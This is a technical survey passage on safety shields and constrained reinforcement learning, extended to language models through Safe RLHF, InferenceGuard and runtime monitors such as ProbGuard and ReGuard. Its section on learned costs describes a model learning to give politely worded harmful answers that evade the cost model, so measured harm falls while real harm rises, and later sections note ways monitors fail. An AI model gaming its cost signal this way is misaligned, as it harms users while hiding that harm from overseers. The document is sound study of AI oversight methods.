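A designer can also estimate the intervals from data, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does for agents that see the state. The method samples every action in every state from a simulator, computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability and builds a shield for the worst case. The shield keeps the probability of harm below a threshold throughout training, with a stated confidence.

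Samples cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the paper assumes either that the possible transitions are known or that each has a probability of at least p_min. In the second case, the learner adds up the lower confidence limits on the probabilities of the outcomes it has seen. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible unless the data are misleading. With p_min = 0.01 and a 95% interval, an action that always has the same outcome needs about 370 samples to pass this test.

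The shield also avoids the limit shown by Heck and colleagues, that no shield is both safe and fully permissive. It does so by having the agent choose both an action and how to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. Suppose the agent in front of the two doors can listen once and has a budget of 0.1. Before listening, it might reserve a risk of 0.2 for "left" and 0 for "right", which averages 0.1. It may then open a door only if it hears "left". Because the agent commits to this division in advance, the shield needs no assumption about what the agent would have done after the other observation.

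In simulations with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, these shields met their safety thresholds, while shields built from point estimates often missed them when data were scarce. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to detect small violations. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist.

Brorholt and colleagues assume a fixed environment with known possible transitions, and they learn the transition probabilities while the agent trains. They do not need a simulator that can start in any state. Their shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next h steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those closest to the safest. The risk over a whole run can still exceed 5%, and in an aircraft task the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe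 road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs with h = 75, the same rate as without a shield, and in none with h = 100.

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any excessive risk shows up within a known number of steps. Their method trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of harm. At step t, it lets the agent take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a threshold εₜ. They offer three versions, which use known transition probabilities, estimated ones, or no model.

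The paper's main theorem states that the total risk is at most ε if the limits εₜ add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. As stated, it uses the same budget twice, once for the initial risk and once for the later actions. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the run starts with an unavoidable risk of 0.09. If the agent later takes two optional actions with a risk of 0.04 each, which limits of 0.045 allow, the total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.96² ≈ 0.16. Subtracting the initial risk from ε before dividing the rest among the limits would repair the theorem.

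When the probabilities are unknown, the guarantee also requires the agent to try every action in every state many times. With 100 states, a horizon of ten steps and an error of 0.01, it must try each action about 10⁸ times in each state, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The agent cannot collect these data safely, because it has to try the harmful actions too. In experiments on small problems, the method still reached its safety targets in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger problems. A version for camera images replaces the estimated probabilities with a neural world model, and its guarantee depends on that model being accurate.

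All these learned shields except this last version assume that the agent sees the state. Extending them to hidden states would require data that includes the true state. For instance, to measure how often listening gives the right answer, the designer has to know where the hazard is.

### The approaches compared

| Approach | What must be known | Type of requirement | Does it hold during training? | What breaks it |
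|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based avoidance shield | Every real transition (extra ones do no harm), the observations and the unsafe states | Almost-sure avoidance | Yes | A missing transition or observation, a wrong label, a bypass |
| Support-based reach-avoid shield | Exactly the real transitions, the observations, the unsafe states and the goals | Almost-sure reach-avoid | Yes for avoiding harm; reaching the goal also needs a fair policy | The same failures, or a transition that exists only in the model |
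| Interval shield for an unreliable sensor | Exact transition probabilities and labelled test images | Threshold over a fixed number of steps | Yes, with the stated confidence | Sensor errors that differ from those in the test images |
| Model-checked finite-state controller | The full model, including probabilities | Threshold or expected cost | No, only for the finished controller | Wrong probabilities |
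| Robust finite-state controller | The possible transitions and a range for each probability | Worst-case threshold or expected cost | No, only for the finished controller | A probability outside its range |
| Shield from sampled dynamics | The state, a simulator, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Threshold over a whole run | Yes, once sampling is complete, with the stated confidence | A transition rarer than assumed, or a changed environment |
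| Shield that adapts during training | The state and the possible transitions | Limit on risk over the next h steps | No | Harm beyond h steps, unshielded exploration, or poor early estimates |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | A correct cost signal and a way to recover from harm | Expected cost | Usually only on average, if at all | Unobserved harm, too little data, or a different deployed environment |
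| Testing a finished policy | A way to detect harm in independent runs | Threshold, with the stated confidence | No | Too few runs, or test conditions unlike deployment |

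## Applying these methods to language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on such a model turns the text into actions, such as running a command, buying a product or steering a vehicle. Researchers have applied constrained reinforcement learning and verification to these systems. The hardest assumptions to meet are that the cost signal is correct and that the model of the decision problem includes everything that can happen.

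### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two such networks. The reward model R(x, y) scores how helpful answer y is to prompt x, and the cost model C(x, y) scores how harmful it is. The cost model learns from comparisons and also from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The language model then has to

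maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the averages run over prompts and answers. As *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out, adding the cost turns ordinary RLHF into a constrained MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and both scores arrive with the last token.

Training follows the Lagrangian method. PPO trains the language model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where R measures helpfulness and C is the cost model's score for harm. The multiplier λ rises while a moving average of the cost model's scores exceeds the budget. At λ = 4, helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and harm a weight of 0.8. A further penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's answers and the original's discourages large changes.

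*BeaverTails* (2023) presents a dataset of human judgements and describes an early application of these methods to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which supports using separate networks for the two. Learned models, rather than people, scored Alpaca-7B's outputs for reward and cost before and after training.

Later work kept the two scores but changed how the constraint works. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. The paper also describes other variants. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. *Certifiable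 Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that also process images and still estimates the cost with a moving average of learned scores.

### When the cost is itself an estimate

Let H be the true harm of an answer, and suppose that the cost model tries to predict it. Then

E[H] = E[C] + E[H − C].

Training controls only the first term. The second term is the cost model's average error on the trained model's answers, which may differ from the answers developers used to test the cost model.

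Suppose that before training, 20% of answers are harmful and blunt, and another 1% are harmful but politely worded. The cost model detects every blunt answer and misses every polite one, so it underestimates the harm rate by only one percentage point. If polite harmful answers earn the highest helpfulness scores, the language model can learn to give nothing else. The measured cost then falls to zero while the true harm rate rises to 100%. The KL penalty limits this drift, but a divergence of 1 (using natural logarithms) is enough to raise the share of polite harmful answers from 1% to 36%.

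A high-confidence bound on the learned cost accounts for the uncertainty from using a limited sample of prompts, but not for errors in the cost model's scores of the answers. Collecting more prompts would not correct those errors.

A constraint averaged over prompts, like any expected-cost constraint, restricts the model least in rare situations, such as a dangerous request that appears once in a thousand prompts.

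Safe RLHF also uses a fully observable model for a partially observed task. The text is visible, but the harm an answer does may depend on who asked and why. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question, and the cost model must give the same answer the same score in both cases. Even a perfect cost model could therefore estimate only an answer's average harm over the people who send that prompt.

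### An almost-sure claim for generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that aims to keep every answer within its budget, rather than just the average across answers. It selects among possible continuations as the model writes and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The state consists of the prompt, the tokens generated so far and the remaining budget z, which starts at d. After a token with cost c, the budget becomes (z − c)/γ. Costs are never negative, so an exhausted budget stays exhausted. Ho and colleagues tracked a budget in a similar way for the rover, but InferenceGuard subtracts each token's actual cost rather than an expected cost.

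The total discounted cost must stay within d with probability one. To enforce this, Ji and colleagues make the task cost infinite once z reaches zero. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, it exhausts its budget with probability zero, because any positive probability of an infinite cost would make the expectation infinite. The proof therefore assumes that a policy with finite cost exists. Ji and colleagues also show that the argument applies to the language model's internal representation if that representation preserves the costs and transitions.

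They explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which describes the weaker, limit-sure requirement. The theorem itself concerns probability exactly one.

This model is fully observable, and its transitions are deterministic because each step only appends the chosen token to the text. A safe policy is easy to find in principle. If a fixed refusal has a cost below the budget, the model can always give that refusal, much as the agent in front of the two doors can always stop. The theorem therefore does not resolve the difficult part, the cost function, which is again a learned model in the experiments.

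The working program samples several blocks of tokens, keeps the most promising ones and repeats, with no guarantee that any sample contains a safe continuation. On a dataset with 3,400 test prompts, 91.04% of the answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within a budget of 10, a requirement that the ideal policy would always meet. For Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, the figure was 100%. If that test covered all 3,400 prompts, the failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.09% at 95% confidence. These rates also depend on the learned cost model that scored the answers. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, to future work.

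For comparison, a Lagrange penalty was added to several existing methods. Some of these had reasonable average costs, but none kept every answer within the budget. One method, ARGS, could stay safe, but mostly by giving very short answers that earned little reward.

### Monitors that learn a Markov chain

Model checking requires a model of the agent's behaviour, and nobody can write one for a language model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns one from recorded runs. Experts first choose yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state of a Markov chain.

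A program counts the transitions between these states and adds one to the count of every transition the experts consider possible. If the recorded runs contain 30 visits to a state with four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34 instead of zero. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. While the agent runs, the monitor intervenes whenever this probability falls below a threshold θ.

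Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The "stop" version of the monitor ends the run, while the "re-prompt" version adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it continue. The last column gives the calculated highest unsafe rate that the monitor would permit if the learned chain were exact.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Limit if the chain were exact |
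|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 70% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 50% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 30% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 10% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | No limit |

The limit follows because a run that begins with a predicted safety of at least θ would cause harm with probability at most 1 − θ if nobody intervened. Stopping can only reduce that risk if stopping is itself harmless, which may not be true when, for example, the stove is on. Heck and colleagues found that acceptable risks add up over a run with δ-shields. That problem does not arise here because the chain describes one fixed way of behaving, so its prediction already includes the risk of later choices. Re-prompting changes how the agent behaves, so the chain no longer describes it. The unsafe rate with re-prompting is 14.07%, above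 the 10% suggested by the threshold.

The chain is approximate, however. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for one safety property at a time. For a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task because they wanted to see whether the monitor gave useful warnings, not to certify it. Even with enough runs, the true probability of staying safe could be 0.8 when the prediction is 0.9.

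The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor treats the chosen conditions as the full state, but a language model acts on everything in its prompt. Two robots that have just left the kitchen with the stove on are in the same state of the chain, even if only one plans to come straight back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample-size guarantee does not cover errors from such an abstraction.

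They also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose controller is not a language model. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation, but the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

There is little other work of this kind. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) converts an agent's inputs and outputs into transitions of a formal model. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), AgentGuard learns an MDP while the agent runs and repeatedly checks that MDP. The survey found only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard, among the works it included.

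### Keeping the hidden state hidden

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, do begin with a POMDP. The agent receives a text description of a world whose true state it cannot see, and a network summarises its recent history as a vector z. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between state s and failure, with negative values for failure states. The value of a summary is

V(z) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ(sₜ) in the run.

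This smallest distance must not become negative. The guardrail, ReGuard, lets the agent act freely while the predicted value is positive and otherwise hands control to a fallback policy.

The derivation assigns a single world state to each summary. Pandya and colleagues note that several states may fit the same summary, in which case none of them must be a failure state. A support-based shield enforces this condition, but they set it aside to keep the exposition simple. They therefore pose the problem as a POMDP but solve it as if the agent's best guess were the true state.

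ReGuard learns its value function by discounted reinforcement learning, so it has no proof of safety. In simulated driving, it failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a guardrail with access to the true state. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which was not trained for the task, failed in 59.4%. When an action led to a failure that the fallback policy could not prevent, ReGuard predicted this only 56% of the time. In a shopping task, it kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions, the same as GPT-4o. Training requires a simulator that reports harmful outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many domains.

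*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stops an agent from sending out confidential data when the probability of a leak might exceed a threshold. The calculation includes uncertainty about the hidden state, which consists of which files are sensitive and which tools have failed. A classifier supplies a range for the probability that each file is sensitive, and test data give an upper limit on how often a redaction tool fails. Fixed rules describe what each command does. For example, a copy is sensitive if the original is, and a merged file is sensitive if either part is.

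Suppose file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The agent redacts A, merges the result with B and tries to send the merged file. If all three events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, and the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence is more dangerous when the agent redacts the same file twice. The chance of two failures would then be 0.01, but a tool that misses a passage once will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be 0.1.

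Computing the exact worst case takes exponential time, so the monitor computes an upper bound by solving a smaller problem. On short command sequences from the Intercode benchmark, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold. A method that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of them. The experimenters generated the error rates at random, so these results show that the bound is accurate but not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. The proof assumes that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often.

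The bound weakens as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 0.02 probability of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files were independent.

A designer who has a POMDP of the task can also give the language model a belief about the hidden state. A language-model agent normally acts on its history without an explicit belief, as Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) observe in *Belief-State Engine*. Their program computes the belief by Bayes' rule and passes only the belief to the language model. This improved the agent's reward and the accuracy of its beliefs on the tiger problem and a computer-security task. They prove that the combined system is a valid policy for the belief MDP, but a valid policy is not necessarily safe.

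### World models with proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes basing AI safety more generally on formal guarantees. An AI system would have a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines acceptable behaviour, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

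The proposal allows an incomplete model of the world. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overapproximate these effects where feasible. If it includes them all, extra transitions are harmless for an avoidance shield.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models themselves. An agent would improve its predictions through experience while building a simpler symbolic model for a verifier to analyse. The paper cites earlier work that learned world models and measured how much the simplified version differed from the original.

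An objection to these methods is that no adequate model exists for an open environment. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that even simple command sequences contained commands whose effects were unclear. They call the scripts that real agents write and run "impossible to model in advance". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a language-model agent typically has neither an explicit environment model nor a specification that a program could check. For example, the requirement that the agent's reasoning be correct is not generally a condition on states. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. A 2026 tutorial by Goodall and colleagues lists, as a research question, whether any guarantee is possible when the environment's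 dynamics are truly unknown.

Overapproximation resolves part of this objection. A monitor can treat everything a script writes as sensitive whenever the script could have read a sensitive file, so it doesn't need to know what the script does. This is sound as long as the operating system confines the script to the files and connections in the model. However, an agent with access to one confidential file could not send out anything its scripts produced. In a more open environment, the model must allow for more possibilities, so the monitor blocks more harmless actions.

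The proposal is therefore most plausible where designers can list the dangerous actions in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* suggests shields for irreversible tool calls and permission boundaries, together with uncertainty estimates for failures such as a confident wrong answer. To verify a requirement such as "no answer helps anyone cause harm", a designer would need a model of how people use the answers and a definition of harm precise enough for a verifier to check.
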